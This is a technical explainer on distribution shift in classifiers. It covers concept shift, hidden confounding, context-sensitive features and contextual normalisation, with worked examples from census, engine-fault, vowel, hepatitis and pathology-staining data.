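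The concept-shift estimate can be too high. If a disease becomes steadily more common with age, following the same rule everywhere, matching people of 39 with people of 61 will still turn up different labels, and the method will count the difference as concept shift. Noisy labels also inflate the estimate. If every patient in two identical hospitals had a 50% chance of being ill whatever the symptoms, half of the matched pairs would have different labels even though nothing had changed. Chen and Xia prove a limit on this second bias, but the limit is small only when the features predict the class well. When contexts barely overlap, the estimate can indicate a problem, but it cannot replace labelled examples that fill the gap.

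### What changes in real tables

Most research on correcting shifts has assumed covariate shift. To see how often that holds, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts*, applied DISDE to 169 pairs of contexts in which accuracy fell by more than eight points. The data came from the US census and from traffic records, and most of the pairs were different states or cities. In 87% of the pairs, the changed relation accounted for more than half of the loss. (The paper's introduction puts the share at 80%.) Seven of their examples show the range:

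| Data and change of context | Points lost | Share from the changed relation |
|---|---|---|
| Taxi data, New York to Bogotá | 16.1 | 100% |
| Income, California to Puerto Rico | 10.3 | 89% |
| Residential mobility, Mississippi to Hawaii | 8.3 | 82% |
| Public health coverage, Nebraska to Louisiana | 16.5 | 62% |
| Road accidents, California to Oregon | 21.6 | 60% |
| Public health coverage, 2010 to 2017 | 6.4 | 13% |
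| Income in California, mostly young to mostly old | 11.2 | 0% |

Liu and colleagues constructed the last example themselves because the only strong covariate shifts they could find among the natural examples were over time. They suspect missing variables are the main reason. A census form records a person's job and schooling but not the local cost of living or the state of the economy. Most of what determines a photograph's label is in the picture, so they expect concept shift to be rarer in images.

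These percentages do not separate label shift from other changes in the relation. If fewer people earn a high income in Puerto Rico than in California, correcting the class frequencies might recover part of the loss attributed to the relation in the table. The result still counts against general-purpose remedies. In the 2024 revision of the study, *Rethinking Distribution Shifts*, Liu and colleagues tried 60,000 configurations of methods, including ones that train for the worst case within a range of possible shifts. The worst-case methods did no better than ordinary training, and the type of model and its settings mattered more than the details of the worst case.

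Once we know that the relation has changed, we need to find where. Liu and colleagues train one model per context and use a small decision tree to describe the people for whom the two models' predictions differ most. For California and Puerto Rico, these were college-educated people in management, business and teaching. A weakness of this approach is that the difference between the predictions also includes both models' errors.

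Lyu, Turcan and Wilder (2026), in *Explaining Concept Shift with Interpretable Feature Attribution*, avoid training a second full model. Their method, SGShift, leaves the old model as it is and uses labelled data from the new context to learn a correction:

new score = old score + δ₁x₁ + δ₂x₂ + … + δₖxₖ

A penalty on the total size of the corrections δ pushes most of them to zero, and the features whose corrections stay non-zero are the possible causes of the drop in accuracy. A stricter version adds a decoy for each feature, which is a synthetic copy with the same correlations to the other features but no link of its own to the outcome. This version keeps a feature only if the feature's correction is clearly larger than its decoy's.

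Lyu and colleagues tested the method on three sets of health records after altering the effects of randomly chosen features. When they altered only a few features, the strict version ranked altered features above unaltered ones with an AUC of 0.86 to 0.99, compared with 0.76 to 0.83 for the best of three alternatives. In the hospital expense records, 100 labelled examples from the new context were enough to find more than half of the altered features at a false-positive rate of 5%.

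They also applied SGShift to the unaltered records. One model, trained on data collected before the Omicron variant, predicted hospital admission with COVID-19. When they applied it to later data, SGShift ranked respiratory failure first among the features and gave it a negative correction, which fits other evidence that Omicron caused less severe lung disease. Across the three sets of records, corrections that used fewer than a third of the features recovered 90% of the lost performance, while importance weighting recovered at most 15%.

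That comparison is somewhat unfair to importance weighting, which used only the inputs from the new context, while SGShift also learned from the labels. Lyu and colleagues also suspect that they had too little data for the weighting to work. A short list of features does not identify the cause of the drop in accuracy. A correction on "respiratory failure" improves the predictions whether the virus changed or doctors began to record the diagnosis differently, and a developer has to find out which happened before deciding whether to repair the data or update the model.

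### An unrecorded cause

Several kinds of shift often appear together, and a single unrecorded variable can produce them all. Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues (2025), in *When Shift Happens*, call this hidden confounding shift. A confounder is a variable U that influences both the inputs and the outcome. A state's economic policy, for example, may affect both household income and who receives food stamps. The probability of an outcome given the recorded inputs is an average over the possible values of U:

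P(Y | X) = Σ P(Y | X, U = u) × P(U = u | X), summed over all values u

Suppose U always acts in the same way but its typical value differs between contexts. The inputs and outcomes then both change, because U influences both. P(Y | X) also changes, because the average above weights the values of U differently, and P(X | Y) changes in a similar way. The standard remedies for covariate shift and label shift each assume that one of these conditional distributions stays fixed, so neither is enough.

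Hidden confounding can even reverse a trend, an effect known as Simpson's paradox. Reddy and colleagues illustrate it with synthetic data in which the outcome, Y, is a number. In one set of their equations, X is 0.3U plus noise and Y is X − 2U plus noise, where U is the hidden confounder. U averages −2 in one training context and 2 in the other. If U hardly varies within a context, Y rises by one unit for each unit of X. But the first context has an average X of −0.6 and an average Y of 3.4, while the second has averages of 0.6 and −3.4. A line through those two points falls by 5.7 units of Y per unit of X.

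A pooled model learns a falling trend because most of the variation in its data lies between the contexts. For a case in the first context with X one unit above the average, the true Y is about 4.4, but the line through the averages predicts −2.3. The line predicts the average of each context correctly, so a developer who checked only averages would find nothing wrong, but it ranks the cases within each context backwards. More data from the same two contexts would make the estimated slope more precise without correcting it. Reddy and colleagues saw similar failures from methods designed to find relations that hold in every context, while a model that also received summary statistics of X for each context recovered the rising trend.

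It is less certain how common hidden confounding is in practice. Reddy and colleagues looked for it in eight real tables, including ones on hospital readmissions, income and food stamps, by estimating how much information the context gives about the inputs and the outcome. Their estimates for all four kinds of change were above zero in every table, which they take as a sign of hidden confounding. But their figures for concept shift cannot be right, because once the inputs are known, the context can add at most one bit of information about a yes-or-no outcome, and seven of the eight estimates are between 1.88 and 2.13. The figures for inputs and class frequencies are more plausible, but shifts in both could also arise without a common cause.

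The West Virginia example is better evidence that a missing variable can cause this kind of drop in accuracy, because Cai and colleagues knew which variable was missing. People in Maryland tend to have more education than people in West Virginia, and education affects employment. When the features left out education, people with the same recorded features had different chances of having a job in the two states. Adding education to the West Virginia data and retraining raised accuracy in Maryland by nine points without any training examples from Maryland. A developer who can't explain a concept shift has to use knowledge of the subject to decide which unrecorded variable is worth collecting.

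## Deciding whether a context variable can help

Education improved the predictions for Maryland, but many other variables would not have helped. The day of the week someone filled in the census form is probably unrelated to employment, and year of birth adds almost nothing when the form already gives age. Some variables shift the probabilities, but never enough to change the predicted class. Collecting a variable costs money, so it is worth checking first whether it can help.

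### Primary, contextual and irrelevant features

In the thermometer example, temperature was a primary feature and exercise a contextual one. As Turney defined these terms in 1993, a primary feature changes the probability of some class by itself, and a contextual feature does so only in combination with others. A feature that does neither is irrelevant. In vowel recognition, the strength of the sound at different pitches is primary, the speaker's accent is contextual, and the speaker's hair colour is irrelevant.

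Turney illustrated the definitions with an invented table of probabilities for a class Y and three features, x₁, x₂ and x₃, each of which can be 0 or 1. The value of x₃ makes no difference to any prediction, so x₃ is irrelevant. That leaves four combinations:

| x₁ | x₂ | Share of all cases | Probability that Y = 1 | Best guess for Y | Cases guessed right, as a share of all cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
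| 0 | 0 | 20% | 0.70 | 1 | 14% |
| 0 | 1 | 30% | 0.47 | 0 | 16% |
| 1 | 0 | 20% | 0.30 | 0 | 14% |
| 1 | 1 | 30% | 0.53 | 1 | 16% |
| All | | 100% | 0.50 | | 60% |

With no information about the features, P(Y = 1) is 0.5. It falls to 0.44 if x₁ = 1 and rises to 0.56 if x₁ = 0, so x₁ is a primary feature. The best rule that uses x₁ alone predicts the opposite of x₁ and is right 56% of the time.

P(Y = 1) is exactly 0.5 whether x₂ is 0 or 1, so x₂ alone predicts Y no better than chance. But among cases with x₁ = 1, learning that x₂ = 1 raises P(Y = 1) from 0.44 to 0.53, which changes the best prediction from 0 to 1. Because x₂ helps only in combination with x₁, it is a contextual feature. The best rule using both features predicts the opposite of x₁ when x₂ = 0 and the same value as x₁ when x₂ = 1, and it is right 60% of the time.

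The whole gain of four points comes from the cases with x₂ = 1, where accuracy rises from 46.7% to 53.3%. When x₂ = 0, the guesses stay the same, but we learn that they are right 70% of the time instead of 56%, which would help a clinic that sends doubtful cases to a specialist.

### Redundant features

The 1993 definition could miss useful features that duplicate each other, because it counted a feature as contextual only if it changed the probabilities when all the other features were already available. Suppose a clinic records exercise twice, on a questionnaire and from a fitness band, and the two records always agree. Neither record adds information once the other is known, so the definition would call both irrelevant. But deleting both would lower the accuracy of the clinic's thermometer test from 97.7% to 75%.

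John, Kohavi and Pfleger (1994), in *Irrelevant Features and the Subset Selection Problem*, showed that several published definitions of relevance failed on a similar example. It has five features, each 0 or 1. Y is 1 when exactly one of X₁ and X₂ is 1, and X₄ is always the opposite of X₂. X₃ and X₅ are unrelated to Y. A definition that holds all the other features fixed accepts X₁ but rejects X₂ and X₄, because each can replace the other. If only X₁ is kept, no rule can predict Y better than chance. John and colleagues therefore called a feature strongly relevant if removing it always loses information, and weakly relevant if it adds information only when certain other features are missing.

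Turney, in *The Identification of Context-Sensitive Features* (1996), used their work to repair the definition. He based it on a feature's minimum context size, the smallest number of other features it needs before it provides any information about the class. This size is zero for a primary feature and at least one for a contextual feature. A feature is irrelevant if no combination of other features makes it informative. Both of the clinic's exercise records now count as contextual, because each helps in combination with temperature and so has a minimum context size of one.

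Applying this definition to real data is harder. Turney points out that chance makes the class frequencies differ a little between the values of any feature, so every feature will look primary unless the developer ignores small differences. There are also too many combinations of features to check. With 20 features, each one can be combined with 524,288 different subsets of the other 19.

### When the context also predicts the class

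Whether a variable is contextual in Turney's sense can depend on how people collected the data. In the engine data, air temperature could not predict faults by itself because engineers had planted the faults. In the vowel data, the speaker's sex could not predict the vowel because every speaker said each of the eleven vowels equally often. In an airline's ordinary maintenance records, air temperature would be a primary feature if some faults were more common in cold weather.

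Age is even harder to classify. Turney classed it as contextual for hepatitis patients, but admitted that it could plausibly be primary. The evidence came from a classifier that gives each patient the same outcome as the most similar patient in the training data. It was right in 393 of 550 test cases without age and in 390 with age. That difference is tiny, especially since the 550 cases came from ten random splits of the same 155 patients. The comparison also does not test the definition, because Turney added age to 17 other features instead of using it alone. Age could predict survival by itself and still add little to the other features.

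Age is plainly a primary feature for some diseases. *Development and validation of a dementia risk prediction model* (Pakpahan, Guan and colleagues, 2026) reports on 11,143 people aged 65 and over in seven low- and middle-income countries, of whom 1,069 developed dementia. It measures predictions with the c-statistic, roughly the probability that a model gives a higher risk to someone who develops the disease than to someone who does not. Age alone scored 0.71, and adding four other factors, including physical activity and high blood pressure, raised the score only to 0.74.

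Most researchers would still call age part of the context, so common usage is wider than Turney's. Sutera, Louppe and colleagues (2016), in *Context-dependent feature analysis with random forests*, found it "unnatural" to require that the context be uninformative by itself. In their definition, a feature depends on the context if the amount of information it gives about the class changes once the context is known. In Turney's table, x₁ gives 0.010 bits of information about Y when we ignore x₂. It gives 0.119 bits when x₂ = 0 and 0.003 bits when x₂ = 1, so x₁ depends on x₂.

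Sutera and colleagues also proved that if a context variable is irrelevant, no feature depends on it. As a quick preliminary check, they suggest adding the variable to the inputs of a random forest, a model that combines many decision trees, and measuring how much it improves the trees. If it doesn't improve them, there is no point in looking for features that depend on it.

### Three conditions for a benefit

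To help correct a classifier, a variable has to improve the prediction when the classifier already has the input, and it matters little whether the variable is primary or contextual. *Towards Context-Aware Domain Generalization* (Müller, Kühmichel and colleagues, 2023) turned this requirement into conditions that a developer can test. In the paper, the classifier receives an input X and a set S of other unlabelled inputs from the same context. For example, X might be a brain scan and S a batch of scans from the same make of scanner. Y is the class, and E is the context, here the make of scanner.

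The conditions use mutual information. I(A; B | C) is the average amount by which learning B reduces the uncertainty about A for someone who already has C. It is zero if B adds nothing. The three conditions are:

- The other inputs help to predict the class: I(S; Y | X) > 0.
- The other inputs help to identify the context: I(E; S | X) > 0.
- The context helps to predict the class: I(Y; E | X) > 0.

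The top condition is the benefit the developer wants, and Müller and colleagues prove that it requires the other two. A batch of scans can improve a diagnosis only by providing information about the scanner, so the batch is useless if it doesn't help identify the scanner or if the scanner makes no difference to the diagnosis.

Meeting both requirements does not guarantee a benefit. Suppose patients at clinics A and B have the same mix of temperatures, but a low reading indicates illness at A and health at B. Clinic C has no low readings, and high readings mean the same at all three clinics. A batch of readings helps distinguish C from the other two, and knowing the clinic helps interpret a low reading. But the batch cannot distinguish A from B, and only that distinction affects the diagnosis. A benefit is certain if the other inputs identify the context without error and the context helps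 predict the class. In most of the datasets that Müller and colleagues tested, fairly small sets of inputs identified the context almost perfectly.

If someone has recorded the context, the developer can supply E directly, and only the last condition matters. One common case where that condition fails is pure covariate shift. P(Y | X) is then the same in every context, so I(Y; E | X) is zero and context information gives no advantage. The pharmacists' borderline patients, for example, needed no new threshold.

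The condition also fails when the input already reveals the context. If the edge of a scan always shows which make of scanner produced it, a network can learn to read the edge, and supplying the make separately adds nothing. Müller and colleagues suggest that the context could still help to predict the class in this situation. This can be true if the identification is only nearly certain or the model is too simple to use the clue, but not if the input identifies the context with certainty, because E then contains no information that X lacks.

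### Comparing five models

Mutual information is hard to calculate for images or long tables, so Müller and colleagues estimate it by training five models and comparing their performance. Three models predict the class: one from the input alone, one from the input and the set of other inputs, and one from the input and the true context. The other two predict the context, one from the input alone and one from the input and the set.

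If the true context does not improve the prediction of the class, there is no reason to build anything more elaborate. If the true context improves it but the set of other inputs does not, the next step is to check whether the set improves the prediction of the context. The relative improvement in each comparison is the difference between the two scores divided by the simpler model's score.

They first tried this on synthetic data with five contexts and a trend that reverses when the data are pooled, another case of Simpson's paradox. All three conditions held, and the model given the set of other inputs beat the pooled model both in contexts seen in training and in one left out. These models were linear, which suited the data. More flexible models sometimes failed when the context left out was at the end of the range.

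The same approach gave no benefit on two collections of pictures. In PACS, a single picture was enough to identify the style almost perfectly, so more pictures could add little. Telling the classifier the true style did not help either. In OfficeHome, which shows everyday objects in several styles, one picture was not always enough to identify the style, and more pictures helped. But even the true style did not improve object recognition, since the objects' labels are the same in every style, so inferring the style could not help.

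Comparing a context-aware model with a pooled one may miss a real benefit if there is too little data or the context-aware model is badly designed. The context may also appear to add information when it only compensates for a pooled model that is too simple. The improvement in score corresponds to mutual information only if both models are optimal and the score is cross-entropy, which penalises a model for giving the true class a low probability. Accuracy is a rougher guide because it does not change when the context improves the predicted probabilities but leaves the predicted classes the same.

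### Testing whether the relation changes

A statistical test can help show whether an apparent benefit is more than chance. *Prediction-Intervention Games and Invariant Sets* (2026) describes two tests that use the errors of a pooled model. The first checks whether the average error, meaning the true outcome minus the prediction, differs between contexts. The second also predicts the context from the features and checks whether the errors of the two predictions are correlated.

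The simpler test would work on the thermometer data. A pooled model gives people with a reading near 37.8 a 50% chance of being sick, and its average prediction is therefore about 25% for rested people and 75% for people who have exercised. The true figure is 50% in both groups, so the predictions are on average about 25 points too low for rested people and 25 points too high for those who have exercised.

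But neither test would detect the effect of x₂ in Turney's table. When x₂ = 1, the pooled model's prediction for Y is 9 points too high if x₁ = 0 and 9 points too low if x₁ = 1. These errors cancel on average, as do the errors when x₂ = 0, and the errors in predicting Y are, on average, unrelated to the errors in predicting x₂. Tests based on averages can therefore miss a context variable that reverses the meaning of a feature. Comparing models with and without the variable can detect it, if the model can combine features rather than only add their separate effects.

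Some newer tests compare whole distributions. *Testing Homogeneity of Conditional Distributions* (2026) describes one by Gao and colleagues. The test fits a model of the outcomes in one population, uses it to generate outcomes for the other population's inputs, and compares these with that population's real outcomes.

Showing that a context changes how a feature relates to the class takes much less data than showing that it changes the best guess. With about 70 cases from Turney's table, the estimated difference in the relation between x₁ and Y across the two values of x₂ would typically be about two standard errors from zero. Equally strong evidence that the best guess reverses when x₂ = 1 would take about 1,400 cases, because the probabilities there are so close to 50%.

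### How much accuracy the context can add

Zhu and colleagues worked out how much a change in the best guess is worth. They compare the lowest possible error rates of classifiers with three levels of knowledge:

- With no knowledge of the context, the classifier has only the input.
- With partial knowledge, it also has some description of the context.
- With full knowledge, it has the exact relation between inputs and classes in that context.

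For a classifier that predicts the star rating of a product review, for instance, partial knowledge might be a sample of the reviewer's other reviews without their ratings, and full knowledge would be the reviewer's exact rating habits. The lowest possible error cannot rise as knowledge increases, because a classifier can ignore information it does not need.

The gain in accuracy depends on how often the context changes the best prediction and how much more likely the new prediction is to be right than the old one. For a given input and context, let the margin be the probability of the most likely class minus that of the runner-up. Zhu and colleagues prove that the gain from partial knowledge is at least the average margin over all cases, with the margin set to zero where the context doesn't change the best prediction. The gain is at most the share of cases where the context does change it.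 With only two classes, the gain equals the lower bound. In Turney's table, x₂ changes the best prediction in 60% of cases, and the margin there is 0.067 (0.533 − 0.467), so the gain is 0.6 × 0.067, or about four percentage points.

They also give a simpler guarantee for concept shift that changes the best prediction:

gain ≥ γ × ε / 2

Here γ (gamma) is the smallest margin for any input in any context. ε (epsilon) is the probability that two contexts have different best predictions for a random input, when the contexts are drawn independently according to their probabilities given that input. If γ is 0.6 and ε is 0.2, the gain is at least 0.6 × 0.2 / 2 = 0.06, or six percentage points. With two classes, a γ of 0.6 means that the more likely class always has a probability of at least 80%.

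The division by two is necessary because the best answers in two contexts can differ more often than a pooled model's answer differs from the best answer in one of them. Suppose one answer to some input is best in 90% of contexts and another is best in the remaining 10%. Two randomly drawn contexts then have different best answers 18% of the time, but a pooled model that always gives the majority answer misses the best one only 10% of the time.

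This guarantee is often much lower than the true gain. For Turney's table, γ is 0.067 and ε is 0.48, so the guaranteed gain is 1.6 points, while the true gain is four. For the thermometer, γ is zero because a rested person with a reading of exactly 37.2 is equally likely to be sick or healthy. The guaranteed gain is therefore also zero, even though knowing who has exercised adds almost 23 points. The average margin is more useful in practice. If a context-aware model with two classes changes 5% of the predictions and the average margin in those cases is 0.4, a developer can expect a gain of about two points, as long as the model's probabilities are accurate.

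A large change in the probabilities may produce only a small gain in accuracy. In the flu example, the probability of illness at a reading of 37.2 rose from 50% to 90%. But few people have readings between the old and new thresholds, so moving the threshold would raise accuracy only from 97.7% to 98.8%.

Zhu and colleagues also consider the case in which one rule gives the best prediction in every context. Context information then cannot lower the best possible error, but it can still help a model that is too limited to learn that rule. In their example, the inputs in one context lie between 0 and 2, and the class changes at 1. In the other, they lie between 4 and 6, and the class changes at 5. The two ranges do not overlap, so a small decision tree can learn both thresholds without being told the context. A linear classifier has only one threshold, so it must misclassify half the cases in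 one context. If it also receives the context, it can move its threshold and make no errors. This kind of benefit disappears with more flexible models, and the small gains that Zhu and colleagues found on PACS did shrink with larger image networks.

### Four questions to ask

Before using a context variable, a developer can ask four questions, starting with the cheapest to answer:

1. Will the variable be available when the classifier is in use? In the vowel data, giving the classifier the speaker's identity as an input would not have helped, because the test speakers were all new and nothing learned about a particular training speaker applied to them. The speaker's sex was still usable.
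2. Does it vary enough in the training data? Turney left sex out of the hepatitis experiments because 90% of the patients were men. The training data should also cover the values expected in use. When Müller and colleagues predicted bicycle rentals from the weather without any winter data in training, the squared error in winter was 5.7 with context information and 6.1 without it, compared with 2.1 and 2.2 in the familiar seasons.
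3. Does it change the best prediction for the same input? To find out, train a model with the variable and another without it, then compare them on cases that neither has seen. It is also useful to look at which predictions change and how large the margins are. If only the mix of inputs differs between contexts, the variable will not help a model that has already learned the right relation.
4. Can the input already reveal it? Train a classifier to predict the context variable from the other features. If it is almost always right, a flexible model with plenty of data probably does not need the variable as a separate input, though a small model or one with little data may still do better with it.

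## Normalising and weighting features by context

When a recorded variable passes these checks, the simplest way to use it is contextual normalisation, which leaves the classifier unchanged. It can correct many features at once and handle contexts that change the spread of the readings as well as their average.

### The formula and the choices it leaves

Turney replaces each feature x with

v = (x − μ(c)) / σ(c)

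Here c is the context, μ(c) is the feature's expected value in that context, and σ(c) is how much the feature usually varies there. The result, v, is how far a reading lies above or below μ(c), measured in units of σ(c).

In the thermometer example, with half the people sick, readings average 37.2 °C at rest and 38.4 °C after exercise. The standard deviation over sick and healthy people together is 0.67 °C in both groups. A reading of 37.8 °C therefore becomes 0.9 for a rested person and −0.9 for someone who has exercised, and a single threshold at zero classifies 97.7% of people correctly in both groups.

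The formula does not specify how to estimate μ and σ. If the context is a label, such as a speaker or a hospital, developers usually calculate a mean and standard deviation for each group. This requires some data from every new group, but not class labels. If the context is a number, such as the air temperature, a regression can predict the expected reading from it, even for a temperature that never occurred in the data, as long as the trend continues. Dividing the number into bands is a compromise, but patients aged 39 and 40 may then get quite different corrections.

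Developers also have to decide whether to include everyone's readings or only a baseline of cases they know to be healthy. With a healthy baseline, μ is 36.6 at rest and 37.8 after exercise, σ is 0.3 in both, and the average sick person scores 4 in either context. The best threshold is then 2.

Normalising against a healthy baseline also gives informative features more weight. A feature that reacts strongly to illness ends up with large values, while a feature unrelated to illness stays mostly between −2 and 2. Turney lists this as a property of the formula in general, but if μ and σ come from all the cases, every feature ends up with a standard deviation of 1, however useful it is.

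### Weighting

Contextual weighting multiplies each feature by a number that reflects its usefulness. For the vowel data, Turney used the ratio

w = between-class deviation / within-class deviation

The between-class deviation is the standard deviation of the feature over everything one speaker says, averaged over the training speakers. The within-class deviation is its standard deviation over one speaker's repetitions of one vowel, averaged over speakers and vowels. If a feature varies by 6 units over all of a speaker's recordings but by only 2 when the speaker repeats the same vowel, its weight is 6/2 = 3. A feature that varies by 5 units in both cases is mostly noise and gets a weight of 1.

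Turney treated the speaker as the context and calculated both deviations within one speaker at a time. Mixing speakers would let differences between voices inflate the within-class deviation and make good features look unreliable. The resulting weights are the same for every speaker. Turney notes that they could instead vary with the context, as in the earlier example of relying more on a cough after exercise, but did not test this.

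### Engine faults in warm and cool weather

The engine experiment is the best documented of the three. *Contextual Normalization Applied to Aircraft Gas Turbine Engine Diagnosis*, by Turney and Halasz, describes 242 test runs of a single jet engine, which was either healthy or had one of seven planted faults. In each run, the throttle went from idle to high power within a second, and sensors took about 12,000 measurements over 12 seconds. A program reduced these to the timing and height of landmarks such as the peak in thrust. There were 42 or 63 landmarks, depending on the kind of acceleration. The context was five weather readings, including air temperature, pressure and humidity.

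Roughly half of the runs were in October and the rest in November, when it was much colder. Turney and Halasz trained on one month and tested on the other, then swapped the two. They wanted software that could recognise a fault in winter after training only on summer examples of it. They say that a random split might have made the benefit of normalisation less apparent.

They used 16 healthy runs for each of two kinds of acceleration to learn how a healthy engine behaves in different weather. One version of the method took μ from the two runs in the most similar weather and σ from the next six most similar. Using separate runs for μ and σ tends to make σ too large, which they considered safer than making it too small. The other version predicted μ from the weather by linear regression and used a σ that did not depend on the weather.

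After normalisation, they tried two classifiers. The nearest-neighbour classifier gives each run the class of the most similar training run, and the linear model has one linear equation per class. Turney's 1993 papers give the share of the 242 runs that each got right:

| Normalisation | Nearest neighbour | Linear model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 42% | 41% |
| Minimum and maximum of the training data | 42% | 41% |
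| Average and deviation of the training data | 40% | 41% |
| Percentile in the training data | 38% | 31% |
| Average and deviation of the healthy runs, ignoring the weather | 46% | 41% |
| By weather, from the most similar healthy runs | 57% | 43% |
| By weather, from linear regression | 53% | 49% |

Ordinary normalisation, which ignores the weather, hardly helped, so the gain cannot come simply from putting thrust and temperature on the same scale. These results are therefore fairly good evidence that accounting for context helps. The rise from 46% to 57% is the most informative, because both methods used healthy runs and only one accounted for the weather.

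A classifier that always predicted "healthy" would have been right 32% of the time, so 57% is a real but modest improvement. The task was harder partly because some of the planted faults were too small to matter. Nearest neighbour reached 64% with a better way of filling in missing landmarks, and then 74% after Turney and Halasz removed the 38 mildest faults. They chose settings such as the number of neighbours by the score on the test runs, so their best figures are probably a little too high. All the data come from one engine over two months, and the healthy runs covered a wide range of weather. The experiment therefore tested whether the method could recognise known faults in unfamiliar weather when it already had examples of healthy running across that range.

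The normalised values can also help without a classifier. Turney and Halasz suggest colouring a landmark red on the technician's screen when it is more than five deviations from its expected value. Because the weather affects normalised values less than raw ones, the limits can be tighter without causing false alarms.

### New speakers and hepatitis patients

In the vowel data, each recording had ten sound features, which Turney normalised using the speaker's identity as the context. Each test speaker's average and deviation were calculated from that speaker's own recordings, without using their labels. A product would have to store a new customer's speech until it had enough to calculate these values. Turney also tried adding the speaker's sex as a feature, and tested all eight combinations of the three strategies.

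The hepatitis experiment used the same eight combinations. Turney divided the patients into five age bands of equal size, with about 20 training patients in each, and normalised 17 features, 12 of them yes-or-no, within each band. The extra feature was age. These are the results with a nearest-neighbour classifier:

| Strategies | Vowels, right of 462 | Hepatitis, right of 550 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 258 (56%) | 393 (71%) |
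| Extra feature (sex or age) | 253 (55%) | 390 (71%) |
| Normalising | 267 (58%) | 454 (83%) |
| Weighting | 269 (58%) | 393 (71%) |
| Weighting and extra feature | 272 (59%) | 391 (71%) |
| Normalising and extra feature | 273 (59%) | 457 (83%) |
| Normalising and weighting | 295 (64%) | 460 (84%) |
| All three | 305 (66%) | 464 (84%) |

On the vowels, normalising alone gained 9 correct recordings, weighting alone gained 11 and adding sex alone lost 5, which adds up to a gain of 15, but the three strategies together gained 47. The best earlier result on the same test was 56%, from one of 16 classifiers that another researcher had tried.

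The extra gain probably arises because weighting works properly only when the features have similar scales. Nearest neighbour measures how different two recordings are by adding up their differences on every feature. Suppose feature A typically differs by 10 units between recordings and should have a weight of 1, while feature B typically differs by 1 unit and should have a weight of 3. If we weight the raw features, A contributes 10 to the total and B contributes 3, so the poorer feature still dominates. If we normalise them first, both typically differ by about one unit, and after weighting B counts three times as much as A. Normalising without weighting would give them equal influence, which is better than using the raw features but still gives B too little.

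Turney reports that the extra gain was statistically significant for the vowels but not for hepatitis, where it came to 13 patients out of 550. The size of the gain on the vowels is also uncertain because there were only seven test speakers. Gains of 9 or 11 recordings from a single strategy could easily be due to chance.

The same dependence on scale explains why nearest neighbour gained more than the other classifiers. A linear model can cancel any fixed change of scale, including weighting, by choosing different coefficients. In the engine experiment it classified 100 runs correctly with raw features, and the same number with each of the three fixed rescalings. It did gain from normalising by weather, because the amount subtracted then differs from run to run, and fixed coefficients cannot reproduce that unless the weather is among the inputs. On the vowels, Turney also tried a small neural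 network, whose accuracy rose only from 47% to 51% with all three strategies. A network learns its own feature weights, so supplying them in advance adds little.

This makes the hepatitis result hard to interpret. Nearly all of the gain came from normalising, which both put yes-or-no answers and blood measurements on a common scale and adjusted them for age. Turney reports a run that scaled the features without regard to age for the engine experiment, but not for this one, so little of the 12-point gain may be due to context. The final 84% was slightly better than the 80% and 83% that other researchers had reported on the same data, but that comparison doesn't show how much the age bands contributed.

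### When the share of sick people differs between contexts

Subtracting a context's average can do serious harm when class proportions differ between contexts. Suppose a clinic sees rested patients, half of them sick, and temperatures average 37.8°C among the sick and 36.6°C among the healthy. The overall average is 37.2°C, and after subtracting it the clinic uses a threshold of zero. A second clinic also sees rested patients, with the same temperatures in each group, but 90% of them are sick. Its average is 0.9 × 37.8 + 0.1 × 36.6 = 37.68°C.

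If the second clinic subtracts its own average, a typical sick patient scores 37.8 − 37.68 = 0.12. That is only 0.4 standard deviations above the threshold, so the classifier detects about 66% of sick patients. Without normalisation, the old threshold of 37.2 would have detected 97.7%. Normalisation does worse here because the clinic's high average is due to the illness, not to a peculiarity of the clinic.

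| Share of patients who are sick | Average subtracted | Sick patients detected | Healthy patients cleared | Sick patients detected with a healthy baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 36.72 | almost 100% | 66% | 97.7% |
| 50% | 37.20 | 97.7% | 97.7% | 97.7% |
| 90% | 37.68 | 66% | almost 100% | 97.7% |
| 100% | 37.80 | 50% | – | 97.7% |

Dividing by the deviation doesn't help, because it leaves the threshold at zero. Regression has the same weakness. If older patients are more often sick, a regression of temperature on age over all patients will attribute part of the fever to age and remove it.

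A healthy baseline avoids the problem because the average temperature of healthy people doesn't depend on how many sick people are in the waiting room. The clinic subtracts 36.6, and the threshold stays 0.6 degrees above that. For the same reason, the engine experiment avoided the problem even if faults were more common in one month than in the other. However, someone has to know which cases are healthy, in every context or at least in enough contexts to fit a regression. The method also assumes that illness adds about the same amount, relative to the spread, in each context.

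The vowel experiment was safe for a different reason. All the speakers said the same vowels equally often, so their averages differed only because their voices did. In ordinary speech, the mix of vowels may differ between speakers, and a customer who has said little except "please" and "three" would get a misleading average. Asking new users to read a fixed passage would give them all the same mix. If a few labelled cases are available, a developer can also average each class separately and take the midpoint, which gives 37.2 in both clinics.

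The hepatitis experiment had neither safeguard. If deaths were more common in the older bands, normalising within bands would have removed some of the information that predicts death. Accuracy rose anyway, so any such loss was smaller than the gain from normalising.

A small sample causes a milder form of the same problem. Even if half of all patients are sick, a sample of ten will often include six or seven who are. A clinic that estimates its average from ten random patients would be right about 95% of the time instead of 97.7%. With a hundred patients, most of that loss disappears.

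### Speech and stained tissue

Speech engineers have long used the same formula, which they call cepstral mean and variance normalisation. A microphone strengthens some pitches and weakens others by roughly constant factors. Speech recognisers usually work with logarithms of the sound's strength, and since log(a × s) = log a + log s, a constant factor a adds the same amount to every moment of the recording. Subtracting the recording's average removes it. This works well for a long recording, but a one-word command contains so few sounds that its average depends heavily on the word, which is the same problem as in the second clinic.

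In pathology, the context is the laboratory. Before examining tissue under a microscope, laboratories usually stain it with haematoxylin, which turns cell nuclei blue-purple, and eosin, which turns most of the rest pink. The shades vary with the chemicals, the procedure and the scanner. Stain normalisation recolours each image to resemble a reference image, usually with one of two classical methods.

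Reinhard's method is contextual normalisation applied to colour. It describes each pixel by its lightness and two colour values, and adjusts each of the three so that its average and deviation match those of the reference:

new value = (old value − image average) / image deviation × reference deviation + reference average

Macenko's method converts the image's colours to optical density, a logarithmic scale on which the effects of two stains add up, and estimates each stain's colour in the image. It then calculates how much of each stain every pixel contains and redraws the image with the reference colours.

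Reinhard's method can remove part of the evidence for a tumour. Tissue packed with tumour cells has more nuclei and is therefore more purple, whichever laboratory prepared it, and forcing its average colour to match the reference can reduce that difference. Macenko's method should suffer less from this because it tries to separate a stain's colour from its amount, although it also adjusts the overall strength of each stain.

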